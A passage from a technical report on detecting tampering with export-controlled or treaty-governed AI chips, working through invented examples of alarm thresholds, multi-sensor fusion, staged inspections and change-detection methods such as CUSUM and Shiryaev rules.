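The previous section left the base rate uncertain by several powers of ten. A minimax rule chooses the threshold whose highest expected cost across all base rates is lowest. In the method described in Purdue University's notes, the designer finds the test with the lowest expected cost for each base rate, identifies the base rate at which that lowest cost is greatest, and uses the test for that base rate. The expected cost of that test is no higher at any other base rate.

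For the sensor and costs in the worked case, the worst base rate is about 35%. The minimax threshold would cause about 24,000 false alarms a week in the example fleet to guard against tampering with a third of all governed chips, which the random inspections described earlier could easily rule out.

Cárdenas and colleagues limit the base rate to a plausible range and find that the worst value is the top of that range in most practical cases. If inspectors have opened 1,000 random chips and found no tampering, the top of the range is 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 altered chips. The next table shows the expected weekly cost of preparing for each of the two numbers of altered chips, both when that number is correct and when the other is.

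| Threshold chosen for | Cost if 10 chips are altered | Cost if 3,000 chips are altered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 altered chips | $201,000 | $36.6 million |
| 3,000 altered chips | $2.3 million | $4.4 million |

Preparing for 3,000 altered chips costs an extra $2.1 million a week if there are only ten, and saves about $32 million a week if there are 3,000. On these figures, it is worth doing if the chance that there are 3,000 is above about 6%. It would also require about 2,300 inspections of unaltered chips a week, which few inspectorates could manage.

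### Waiting before acting

A regulator can also wait for more readings before responding. Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan studied this choice for computer networks in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (INFORMS Journal on Computing, 2008). Their waiting-time policies specify how long to wait after a signal before acting on it.

They found the optimal waiting time using dynamic programming, which accounts for each decision's effect on later ones. Because that policy is hard to implement in many situations, they also derived a simpler, "myopic" one. In their simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than two kinds of rule common in practice, Bayes policies and "*m*-strike" policies (which act after a set number of signals). The simulations modeled hackers among ordinary users, so the ranking might differ for chips.

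A related conference paper, *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), compared adjusting the detector's configuration with adjusting only the waiting time. Adjusting the configuration reduced costs significantly, even when the policy considered only the current period.

Waiting is worthwhile if the expected harm during the delay is less than the expected saving from avoiding a needless response. Suppose another week of readings would show whether the chip had been tampered with. In the worked case, an alarm with a 1% chance of being true carries $10,000 of expected harm for that week, so a $1,000 inspection shouldn't wait. If the only response would cost an innocent owner $1 million, waiting is much cheaper than acting.

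Responding to every alarm can be wasteful even if none are false. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) describes a system with three states and three possible actions. Even with perfect detectors, not responding at the intermediate stages of an intrusion and relying on occasional resets was sometimes better in the long run. A comparable policy for chips would be to reinstall trusted firmware on a schedule, which might deal with software tampering cheaply but wouldn't undo a physical alteration.

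### Matching the threshold to the response

A single sensor can have several thresholds, one for each response. *Improving Intrusion Prevention Models* proposes a dual-threshold approach for a hybrid system that detects attacks and protects against them in real time. For governed chips, responses range from keeping a log to destroying the processor.

The next table keeps the base rate at 1 in 100,000 and d′ at 6.03. Each response is assumed to prevent the same $1 million of harm if the chip has been altered, and the costs of responding to an unaltered chip are invented.

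| Response | Cost if the chip is unaltered | Likelihood-ratio threshold | False alarms a week | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote query | $10 | 1 | about 1,300 | 99.9% |
| On-site inspection | $1,000 | 100 | 79 | 98.8% |
| Licence suspension | $10,000 | 1,000 | 16 | 96.9% |
| Permanent disablement | $1 million | 100,000 | 0.4 | 86.6% |

Logging needs no threshold, since storing every reading costs almost nothing and the weak ones may be useful later. Remote queries are cheap enough that about 1,300 a week can go to unaltered chips. A query may prevent little harm by itself, and it mainly helps to decide whether a more severe response is justified.

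Key erasure's place in the table depends on who can undo it. If the manufacturer can verify the chip and issue new keys within a day, erasure resembles a short licence suspension. If nobody can restore the keys, the owner has effectively lost the chip. The more drastic options that O'Gara and colleagues list, such as releasing acid onto the silicon or shattering it with a material that expands when heated, can't be reversed.

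The $1 million for permanent disablement covers an interrupted training run as well as the chip. If the regulator used the base rate of 3 in 1,000 from the minimax example to set this threshold, the sensor would wrongly disable about 35 chips a week in the example fleet instead of fewer than one.

Severe responses usually need more evidence than one reading. *Near-Optimal Blacklisting* (2012) considers when to expel a node, such as a computer in a file-sharing network, that might be malicious. No single observation is enough to show that a node is malicious, so the paper's algorithms collect observations until expelling the node is better than keeping it. One of them weighs the harm of removing honest nodes against the harm of keeping malicious ones too long, and there is a proven limit on how much worse it does than an observer who knows which nodes are malicious.

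There isn't always time to collect more evidence. Petrie and Aarne want permanent disablement to happen before an attacker can extract the keys or bypass the checks, so the system can't wait for next week's reading. The designer then has to get the low false-alarm rate from the sensor itself, perhaps by combining several measurements taken at the same moment.

### False alarms that disable chips

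O'Gara and colleagues' warning about false alerts in large clusters applies most strongly to automatic disablement. The table shows a cluster of 100,000 unaltered chips, each checked once a week. The last column gives the chance that a 13-week training run finishes without losing a chip, assuming false alarms are independent.

| False-alarm rate per check | Chips wrongly disabled a week | Chips wrongly disabled a year | Chance of none in 13 weeks |
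|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 5,200 | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 520 | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 52 | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 88% |

A 99% chance of an undisturbed run would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 130 million checks. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take about 390 million independent checks without a false alarm, or 75 years of weekly checks on the whole cluster.

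Losing one chip may not matter much if the developer has spares and saves the state of the training run often. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would typically tolerate hardware guarantees that raise costs by 1% to 2%. If chips last five years, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 26,000 per weekly check would wrongly disable 1% of them. In the 100,000-chip cluster, that would disable nearly four chips a week. Even if the replacement cost is acceptable, four interruptions a week might be too many, so a developer needs to count the lost training time separately.

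Faults that occur together, such as those caused by a bad firmware update, are more dangerous. Spare chips would cover a steady loss of one chip a week. An update that disabled 520 chips on the same day once every ten years would cause the same average loss, but it could stop the training run until replacements were installed.

### Export controls and treaties

An export-control programme might face a fairly high base rate of tampering. If 3% of chips are diverted and smugglers alter one in 30 of those, the base rate is one in 1,000. At that rate, if a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio threshold is 1. A first sweep of a million chips with the sensor from the worked case would produce about 2,300 alarms, of which 44% would be true. The programme might not be able to inspect every flagged chip, but it could justify each inspection fairly easily.

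Under a treaty that both sides mostly observe, the base rate might be 1 in 10 million. With the same costs, the likelihood-ratio threshold would rise to 10,000. The sensor would raise about three false alarms a week, and only about 3% of alarms would be true.

Under a treaty, however, the harms from misses and false alarms probably wouldn't be the same. An undetected violation could be far more harmful than one smuggled chip. If a miss were a million times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to 10, and the sensor would raise about 340 false alarms a week. Only about one alarm in 3,400 would be true, so inspectors would need a way to check alarms without either side regarding the check as an accusation. If each false alarm instead caused a diplomatic dispute, false alarms would be much more harmful, and the threshold would have to rise again.

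## Confirming an alarm with further checks

A second check can raise the chance that an alarm is true from 0.9% to about 90%, but only if the faults that cause false alarms in the first check don't also trigger the second. Each further check also wrongly clears some altered chips. In the five-step sequence below, the first check catches 90% of altered chips, but the full sequence confirms only about 64% of all altered chips.

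### A second check on the same chip

In each sweep of the example fleet, the sensor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 raises about nine true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Suppose inspectors run a different check on those 1,009 chips, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. On average it confirms 8.55 of the true alarms and one of the false ones, so about 90% of confirmed alarms are true. A confirmation multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.95 ÷ 0.001, or 950.

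Now suppose that overheating can trigger both checks, and that 20% of the chips with a false alarm on the first check also fail the second. The second check then confirms 8.55 true alarms and 200 false ones, so only about 4% of confirmed alarms are true. The second check's likelihood ratio falls from 950 to 4.75, even though its false-alarm rate across the whole fleet may still be 0.1%.

Even a much smaller overlap makes confirmed alarms less reliable. If 1% of the first check's false alarms come from a fault that always triggers the second check, about 44% of confirmed alarms are true. Eliminating all the second check's other false alarms would raise this only to 46%.

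### Conditional independence and common causes

Two checks are conditionally independent if, among tampered chips and separately among untampered chips, the result of one check doesn't help predict the result of the other. Across the whole fleet, the results of two good checks will still be correlated, because both respond to tampering.

Medical data show that repeated tests can be far from independent. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed results from patients who took the same test for blood in the stool twice. Of 1,299 people without bowel cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the results had been independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. A likely reason is that bleeding has causes other than cancer, which persist between tests.

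Suppliers may not provide the information needed to spot this problem. According to *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, manufacturers of medical tests typically don't report how a test's results depend on those of other tests. A buyer of tamper checks can start by listing the benign causes that could affect each check. The entries below are engineering possibilities, not measurements.

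| Benign cause | Enclosure resistance | Remote attestation | Location delay | Visible seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | Reading drifts | Usually unaffected | Reply may be late | Unaffected |
| Power loss | Sensor may lose its reference | No reply | No reply | Unaffected |
| Firmware error | Sensor may misreport | Fails | Reply may be late | Unaffected |
| Authorised repair | Reading changes | May fail if a part is new | Usually unaffected | Broken |

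Attestation is a poor way to confirm a location alarm after a power cut, because both checks need a reply from the chip. A seal is a better choice, although it can't confirm an enclosure alarm after a repair.

A single cause can set off checks that measure different things. *AI Verification*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the software, and monitors that pick up the radiation a system emits while it runs code. A legitimate software update could change both the hash and the radiation.

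A tester can measure how often the checks raise false alarms together by heating unaltered chips, cutting their power and installing faulty firmware, then recording which checks fail. The tester also needs data from chips in service to show how common each fault is. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 3,000 independent false alarms from the first check, none of which also triggered the second, to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 do so.

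The second check should respond to the same tampering as the first but to different faults. An enclosure sensor may detect a drilled housing and miss altered firmware, while attestation may do the reverse. A rule that requires both checks to signal tampering would miss both attacks. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which two tests always disagree and requiring both to be positive detects nothing.

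### Any sensor, all sensors or a weighted sum

A chip with several sensors needs a rule for combining them. If two conditionally independent sensors have detection rates *d*₁ and *d*₂ and false-alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the rates for an alarm when either sensor fires are:

detection rate = 1 − (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂)

false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂)

For an alarm only when both fire, they are:

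detection rate = *d*₁ × *d*₂

false-alarm rate = *f*₁ × *f*₂

Confirming an alarm with a second check follows the "both" rule. The order of the checks affects the cost but not which chips fail both. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on testing for tropical diseases, recommends a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one second, because an expensive second test is acceptable if few people need it.

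A designer can also lower the first threshold when a second check will follow. If readings are normally distributed, accepting a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 from the first sensor raises its detection rate from 90% to 98%. Each week, an independent second check would then confirm 9.3 altered chips instead of 8.55, but inspectors would have to run it on 10,000 unaltered chips and would get ten false confirmations instead of one.

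With three or more sensors, an alarm can depend on a vote. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes the general rule, which raises an alarm when at least *k* of *n* sensors fire. The table applies three such rules to the example fleet, assuming three independent sensors, each with a 90% detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000.

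| Rule | Detection rate | False alarms a week | Share of true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 99.9% | about 3,000 | 0.3% |
| At least two | 97.2% | about 3 | 76% |
| All three | 72.9% | about 0.001 | 99.99% |

Requiring two of three sensors to fire can reduce both false alarms and missed tampering compared with a single sensor, but the low false-alarm rate depends on the sensors' false alarms being independent. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of a sheep disease, calculates the chance that two related tests are both wrong by adding a covariance term to the product of their error rates. If two sensors each have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 0.001 between their false alarms doubles the rate at which both fire, from 1 to 2 in a million.

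A vote also gives reliable and unreliable sensors equal weight. The Chair–Varshney rule instead weights each sensor by its error rates (reviewed in Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*). A sensor that fires adds ln(*d* ÷ *f*) to the chip's score, and a silent one adds ln((1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*)), which is normally negative. Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying the likelihood ratios. The rates below are invented.

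| Sensor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Score if it fires | Score if silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure mesh | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | +6.8 | −2.3 |
| Attestation | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | +6.9 | −3.0 |
| Seal | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | +11.0 | −0.9 |

In the previous section's worked case, an inspection was worthwhile if the likelihood ratio was above 100, which is a score of 4.6. A broken seal with no alarm from the other two sensors scores 5.7, so an inspection is worthwhile. A mesh alarm alone scores 2.9, which isn't enough. If the mesh and attestation alarms both fire and the seal is intact, the score is 12.7, and the chance of tampering in the example fleet is about 77%.

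Abdelkader and colleagues note that this rule is optimal only if the sensors are conditionally independent and their error rates are known. If overheating triggers both the mesh and attestation, for example, adding their scores counts the same fault twice. The rule is also optimal only among rules that use yes-or-no signals, so a system that sends the full readings can do better.

### Following up an alarm in five steps

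Inspectors can begin with checks that cost almost nothing and leave those that take a chip out of service until last.

The inspectorate can start by repeating the reading, which filters out false alarms caused by brief faults. *Cores that don't count* (2021) describes fleeting computing errors that manufacturing tests had missed, and such an error may not recur. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repetition can make even a weak test for a rare condition accurate, but this works only while the repeats remain conditionally independent. A chip with a failed fan will still be hot a minute later, so a reading taken after it cools is more informative. A repeat can miss real tampering if the attacker has already withdrawn a probe, so the inspectorate should keep the original reading.

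A remote challenge then tests whether the right chip is answering. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip either signs it with its private key or feeds it into a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose response depends on tiny manufacturing variations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that ordinary serial numbers don't withstand an adversary. The verifier can also time the reply to check the chip's location. A remote challenge takes little effort, but an attacker who has copied the key can pass the identity test, and so can a chip whose owner has altered only its compute meter.

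Fault logs and nearby chips may provide an innocent explanation. If all eight chips in a server drift together, a shared fan or power supply is a more likely cause than eight separate attacks. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analysed 504 Nvidia B200 chips in a cluster of 63 servers and found that three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. It is therefore also important to compare a chip with its own history.

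Logs are often incomplete. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, but only ten had an XID code, the fault number that Nvidia's driver reports. Lablup also examined 751 measurements, and none was consistently distinctive across failure types. A recorded code may also be poorly documented. In *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), the most frequent error on a group of H100s was XID 136, with 70 events, and Nvidia's manual had no detailed description of it.

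A matching fault is still useful evidence. Lablup cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained a model on up to 16,384 H100s. Even if a single chip caused each one, that is only about one interruption per 300 chip-weeks, so a fault in the same week as an alarm is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, an attacker might cause a fault to give the alarm an innocent explanation, or an operator might edit the log. If the operator has altered every chip in a server, comparing a chip with its neighbours won't reveal anything unusual.

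On-site inspection adds evidence that doesn't rely on the chip's own reports. An inspector can check the seal, look for drill marks and confirm that the chip is where its owner says it is. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, proposes using delay-based location checks first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video walkthrough if there is an anomaly. Video is cheaper, but an operator could stage it or use AI to fake it. Avellar considers site visits too labour-intensive for routine use, and notes that the US export-control agency has a relatively small budget.

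Visits are also politically sensitive. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that states may see them as intrusions on privacy and sovereignty. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest keeping AI data centres away from weapons sites and other places where a passing inspector could learn secrets. A visit can fail to confirm real tampering if the operator swaps the chip before the inspector arrives, or if the alteration is inside the chip's package.

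In a laboratory, inspectors can look inside the package and compare the chip with an untouched one. This is slow and may destroy the chip, and the inspectors need to keep custody of the chip so that nobody can swap it. They can still miss an alteration. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites malicious circuits made by changing the chemical doping of the silicon, which are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

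### Detection through the whole sequence

The table shows what happens to the nine true alarms and 1,000 false ones at each of the five steps. The costs and percentages are invented. Each percentage applies to the chips that reach that step, so it already allows for causes shared with earlier steps.

| Step | Cost per chip | Altered chips kept | Unaltered chips kept | Altered left | Unaltered left | Share altered |
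|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | – | – | – | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Repeat reading | $1 | 98% | 50% | 8.8 | 500 | 1.7% |
| Remote challenge | $10 | 90% | 20% | 7.9 | 100 | 7% |
| Logs and neighbours | $100 | 95% | 20% | 7.5 | 20 | 27% |
| On-site inspection | $1,000 | 90% | 5% | 6.8 | 1 | 87% |
| Laboratory | $20,000 | 95% | 1% | 6.4 | 0.01 | 99.8% |

The overall detection rate is the product of the first check's detection rate and the share of altered chips kept at each step:

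90% × 98% × 90% × 95% × 90% × 95% ≈ 64%

Each step clears at most a tenth of the altered chips that reach it, but together the steps clear more than a quarter of the altered chips that raised an alarm. Fanshawe and colleagues make the related point that a good second test can't help patients the first test missed, because they never receive it.

The sequence costs about $200,000 a week, mostly for laboratory work, and reduces 1,009 possible visits to about 28 before inspectors travel. But some of the chips it clears are still worth visiting. In the previous section's worked case, a $1,000 inspection was worthwhile if the chance of tampering was above about 1 in 1,000. Chips cleared by the repeat reading are below that threshold, at about 1 in 2,800, so they are not worth visiting. Chips cleared by the remote challenge are above it, at about 1 in 450, as are those cleared by logs and neighbours,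 at about 1 in 200.

An inspectorate with enough inspectors should therefore use the remote challenge and the logs to decide which chips to visit first, without removing any from the list. An inspectorate that can make only 20 visits a week would still leave most of these chips unvisited.

Harack and colleagues show how separate mechanisms can make evasion harder. If an attacker has a 20% chance of evading one mechanism and a 5% chance of evading another, and the two are independent, the chance of evading both is 1%. This only works if investigators pursue an alarm from either mechanism. If they act only when both raise an alarm, the attacker needs to evade just one, and has a 24% chance of doing so.

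### Agreeing on the steps in advance

Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, meant for an agreement between rival states, makes inspection part of normal operation. Cameras, sensors or guards protect the equipment, and inspectors check random samples of devices and any seals. Network taps send the verifier hashes of the data centre's traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifier later picks some hashes, and a secure on-site system checks the matching records and repeats the computations.

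If the operator can't produce a matching record, it fails the check outright. If a repeated computation gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the workload, but Cankaya points out that the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Excusing every mismatch would weaken deterrence, while treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement.

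Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on escalating levels of disclosure and investigation that reliably determine whether an anomaly came from technical error or malice. They would first test the system to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them. They would also agree on a tolerated fault rate, above which they would become suspicious. This limit partly protects the operator, because a verifier's device could leak information one bit at a time through deliberate faults. Cankaya does not specify the investigation procedure and asks experts to propose one.

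The agreement on chip alarms could follow the five steps. For each step, it could say what the operator must disclose and how quickly, who keeps custody of a chip, and what happens if the operator refuses. Export rules need similar precision. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a version of the Chip Security Act that would make exporters report any "credible evidence" of tampering. In the invented sequence, that phrase could cover a first alarm with a 0.9% chance of being true or an on-site finding with an 87% chance.

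A procedure that must attribute every alarm to either error or malice will sometimes be wrong. With the invented figures, a chip that fails the on-site inspection but passes the laboratory examination still has about a 26% chance of having been altered. The parties could agree to remove such a chip from service without accusing its owner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, has a comparable rule for AI hardware that existing methods can't adequately verify. The owner must power it off, and inspectors or another approved mechanism must continually verify that it stays off.

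## Adding up weak evidence over time

Some tampering never produces a reading extreme enough to cross a threshold. Suppose an alteration raises a chip's hourly reading by half a standard deviation. A typical reading from the altered chip is only 1.13 times as probable with tampering as without it. By adding up the evidence from successive readings, a monitor could detect this shift in about five days, with one false alarm per chip per 1,000 years. But this calculation assumes that the readings are independent and the baseline is accurate, and both assumptions may be false for real chips.

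The start time of any tampering is also unknown. If the monitor averages every reading since the chip entered service, months of normal readings will dilute the first altered ones. If it averages only the last few hours, noise will hide a small shift.

### Wald's test for a chip that doesn't change

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. The tester takes one reading at a time and adds the natural logarithm of that reading's likelihood ratio to a running total. The tester declares the chip altered if the total reaches an upper limit, declares it unaltered if the total reaches a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading.

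For a false-alarm rate *f* and a miss rate *m*, Wald's approximate limits are:

upper limit = ln((1 − *m*) ÷ *f*)

lower limit = ln(*m* ÷ (1 − *f*))

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 and a miss rate of 10%, the limits are 6.8 and −2.3. If tampering shifts the readings by half a standard deviation, the test needs about 47 readings on average from an altered chip and about 18 from an unaltered one. A test with a fixed number of readings and the same error rates would need 77 readings from every chip.

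Wald's test suits a chip that has just arrived from a shipper, which somebody either altered on the way or didn't. But tampering with a chip in service could start after the test has cleared it, so the test doesn't suit that case. Continuing to add to the total wouldn't help, because an unaltered chip's total falls by 0.125 an hour on average, to about −1,100 after a year. If somebody then altered the chip, the total would take another year to climb back to zero.

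### The CUSUM algorithm

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge solved this problem in 1954 with the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) algorithm, which never lets the total fall below zero. After each reading, the monitor calculates:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + ln(likelihood ratio of the reading))

It raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. If readings are normally distributed and tampering raises them by *s* standard deviations, the logarithm has a simple form. For a reading *x* standard deviations above the untampered average:

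ln(likelihood ratio) = *s* × *x* − *s*² ÷ 2

The table shows invented readings from a chip that somebody alters after hour 3. The monitor is set to detect a shift of one standard deviation, so each reading *x* adds *x* − 0.5 to the running total, and the alarm threshold is 4.

| Hour | Reading (*x*) | Added to the score | CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
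| 3 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.1 | +1.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 1.5 | +1.0 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 1.3 | +0.8 | 4.2 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the sixth reading after the alteration, although no single reading is very unusual. About one reading in 56 from an unaltered chip would exceed even the highest of them, 2.1. The reset to zero at hour 3 discards the evidence that the chip was unaltered until then, but that evidence has no bearing on whether tampering starts at hour 4.

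A threshold of 4 would be far too low in practice. With hourly readings, each unaltered chip would trigger a false alarm about every two weeks.

### Average run length and detection delay

The average run length is the mean number of observations before a monitoring rule raises an alarm on a chip that nobody has tampered with. The detection delay is the mean number of observations between the start of tampering and the alarm. A higher threshold lengthens both, but the average run length grows much faster.

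Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that a CUSUM threshold of *h* gives an average run length of at least e*ʰ*. During tampering the score rises at a steady average rate, so the delay is roughly *h* divided by that rate. Combining the two gives:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) ÷ information per observation

The information per observation, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the chip has been altered, measured in nats. If the readings are normally distributed and tampering shifts their mean by *s* standard deviations, the divergence is *s*² ÷ 2, so a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect.

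No rule can do much better than the CUSUM. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging rules by their worst-case delay across every possible starting time and sequence of earlier readings. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that he showed the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the minimum possible as the average run length grows. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM achieves the minimum exactly.

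Both results assume that the readings are independent, that the monitor knows their distribution before and after the change, and that the change is abrupt and permanent. Nobody yet has good data on whether any of these assumptions hold for tampered AI chips.

Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a later result by Moustakides, which shows that Lorden's measure gives the delay when an adversary sees every reading and uses them to choose when to make the change. A chip's operator might be able to do that, so Lorden's worst case may not be too pessimistic for chips. With the CUSUM, an operator's best moment to start tampering is when the score is zero. Hiding the readings from the operator would help little, because an unaltered chip's score is close to zero most of the time.

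### The price of fewer false alarms

A shift of half a standard deviation provides 0.125 nats of evidence per reading. One false alarm per chip per 1,000 years means an average run length of about 8.8 million hourly readings, and the natural logarithm of 8.8 million is 16. The detection delay is therefore 16 ÷ 0.125 = 128 hours, or about 5.3 days.

A rule applied to each hourly reading separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would take about 78 years on average to detect the same shift.

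However, the example fleet has a million chips, so one false alarm per chip per 1,000 years means 1,000 false alarms a year. To cut that to 10 a year, the average run length must be 100 times longer. This requires raising the threshold by ln(100), or 4.6 nats, which adds only about 37 hours to the detection delay. If tamperers alter ten chips a year and the monitor eventually catches them all, the share of alarms that are true rises from 1% to 50%.

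The next table repeats the calculation for other shifts.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Nats per reading | Delay at 1,000 false alarms a year | Delay at 10 false alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 21 days | 27 days |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 5.3 days | 6.9 days |
| 1 | 0.5 | 32 hours | 41 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 8 hours | 10 hours |

These delays are slightly too long, because a score usually overshoots its threshold. A more accurate approximation gives 4.3 days instead of 5.3 for the half-deviation shift. The frequency of readings affects the delay more. With one reading a week, as in the fleet's standard check, the monitor would need about 87 weeks to detect that shift at 1,000 false alarms a year.

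The designer must also guess the size of the shift in advance. Suppose the designer chooses half a standard deviation and sets the threshold at 16, but the real shift is a quarter of a standard deviation. The score no longer rises on average, so it reaches the threshold only through random variation, which takes about 46 days. If the real shift is a tenth of a standard deviation, it takes about 50 years.

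Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a generalised version that estimates the shift from the readings themselves. As false alarms become very rare, its detection delay approaches that of a monitor given the true shift in advance. But it has to store past readings and search through possible starting times instead of just updating one score.

### The Shiryaev and Shiryaev–Roberts rules

Albert Shiryaev approached the problem through Bayes' theorem. His rule tracks the probability *p* that tampering has already started, and assumes a fixed chance *r* that it starts before each new reading. If *L* is the reading's likelihood ratio, each update has two steps:

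*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

new *p* = *q* × *L* ÷ (*q* × *L* + 1 − *q*)

The first step allows for tampering that started since the last reading, and the second applies Bayes' theorem. The monitor raises an alarm when *p* reaches a chosen level. If the assumptions hold, Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay for a given probability that the alarm comes before any tampering.

An inspectorate can interpret this threshold directly, because if the monitor waits until *p* is 50%, at least half of its alarms should be true. With ten new altered chips a year in a fleet of a million, *r* is about one in 900 million per hour. Raising *p* from that level to 50% takes about 20.6 nats of evidence, the same as the CUSUM threshold that gives 10 false alarms a year.

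The regulator still has to estimate how often tampering starts, but an error has little effect on the delay. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold changes by 2.3 nats and the delay by about 18 hours. The share of true alarms is more sensitive, falling from 50% to about 9% if only one new chip a year is altered instead of ten.

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule leaves out *r* altogether. Its score starts at zero, and after each reading:

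new score = (1 + old score) × *L*

This score adds up the evidence for every possible starting time, whereas the CUSUM uses only the most likely one. On the nine readings in the earlier table, the score ends at about 200. A threshold of about 190 gives the same average run length as the CUSUM's threshold of 4, so this rule would also raise the alarm at hour 9.

*A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) explains that the Shiryaev–Roberts rule is best for detecting a change that comes long after monitoring began, following many false alarms. This fits a chip in service well, if inspectors clear each false alarm and restart the monitor. But the advantage is small. In *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017) simulated correlated readings and found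 that the CUSUM had a slightly shorter delay when the change starts at the worst time for each rule.

Shiryaev's approach can also reduce the number of readings when each one is burdensome, for instance because the chip has to stop work. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a version that skips readings while *p* is low. With normally distributed readings, it cut the number taken by more than half and lengthened the delay by less than 10%. In the example they plot, though, the chance that the change starts before any given reading is 1 in 100, far higher than for chips.

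### Correlated readings, heavy tails and a wrong baseline

A 1.5-day delay is a low price for removing 99% of false alarms. But real readings may break the assumptions behind that bargain.

Hourly readings are often autocorrelated, meaning one reading helps to predict the next. A warm afternoon raises several readings in a row, and the CUSUM counts each as independent evidence. If the correlation between consecutive hours is 0.5 and the threshold is 16, an unaltered chip would trigger a false alarm about once a year instead of less than once in 1,000 years. The fleet would produce roughly a million false alarms a year.

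Polunchenko and Raghavan note that standard monitoring charts give seriously misleading results on correlated data, and that most modified charts use the unpredictable part of each reading. The monitor predicts each reading from the previous one and scores only the difference. This restores the false-alarm rate if the correlation is known. But in this example each reading provides only a third as much information, so the delay rises from 5.3 days to 16.

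Heavy tails cause a different problem, because the formula for normally distributed readings treats an extreme value as overwhelming evidence of tampering. If a loose connector sent one reading 33 standard deviations too high, that reading alone would set off the alarm. To prevent this, the designer could count any reading above three standard deviations as exactly three. At least 12 readings would then have to contribute to an alarm, and the delay in detecting tampering would barely change if the other readings are normally distributed.

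Another solution is to avoid assuming any particular distribution. Madrid Padilla, Athey and colleagues (2016) compared the distribution of recent readings with that of earlier ones in *Sequential nonparametric tests for a change in distribution*. They report that, on measurements of background gamma radiation across a university campus, this method found anomalies substantially sooner than existing methods. This kind of test still needs a reliable sample of normal readings.

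An error in the baseline, the assumed average for unaltered chips, may be the most damaging. If the baseline is a tenth of a standard deviation too low, a threshold of 16 produces about 19,000 false alarms a year across the fleet. If it is a quarter of a standard deviation too low, each unaltered chip raises a false alarm about every 46 days, or 8 million a year across the fleet.

Errors of this size are easy to make. An average of 100 independent readings typically misses the true value by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Reducing the typical error to a hundredth of a standard deviation would take 10,000 readings, or more than a year of data at one reading per hour.

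### Ageing chips and slow tampering

Even a perfect baseline goes out of date. Suppose ageing raises every chip's reading by one standard deviation a year. With a fixed baseline and a threshold of 16, almost every chip would have triggered an alarm by about the fourth month.

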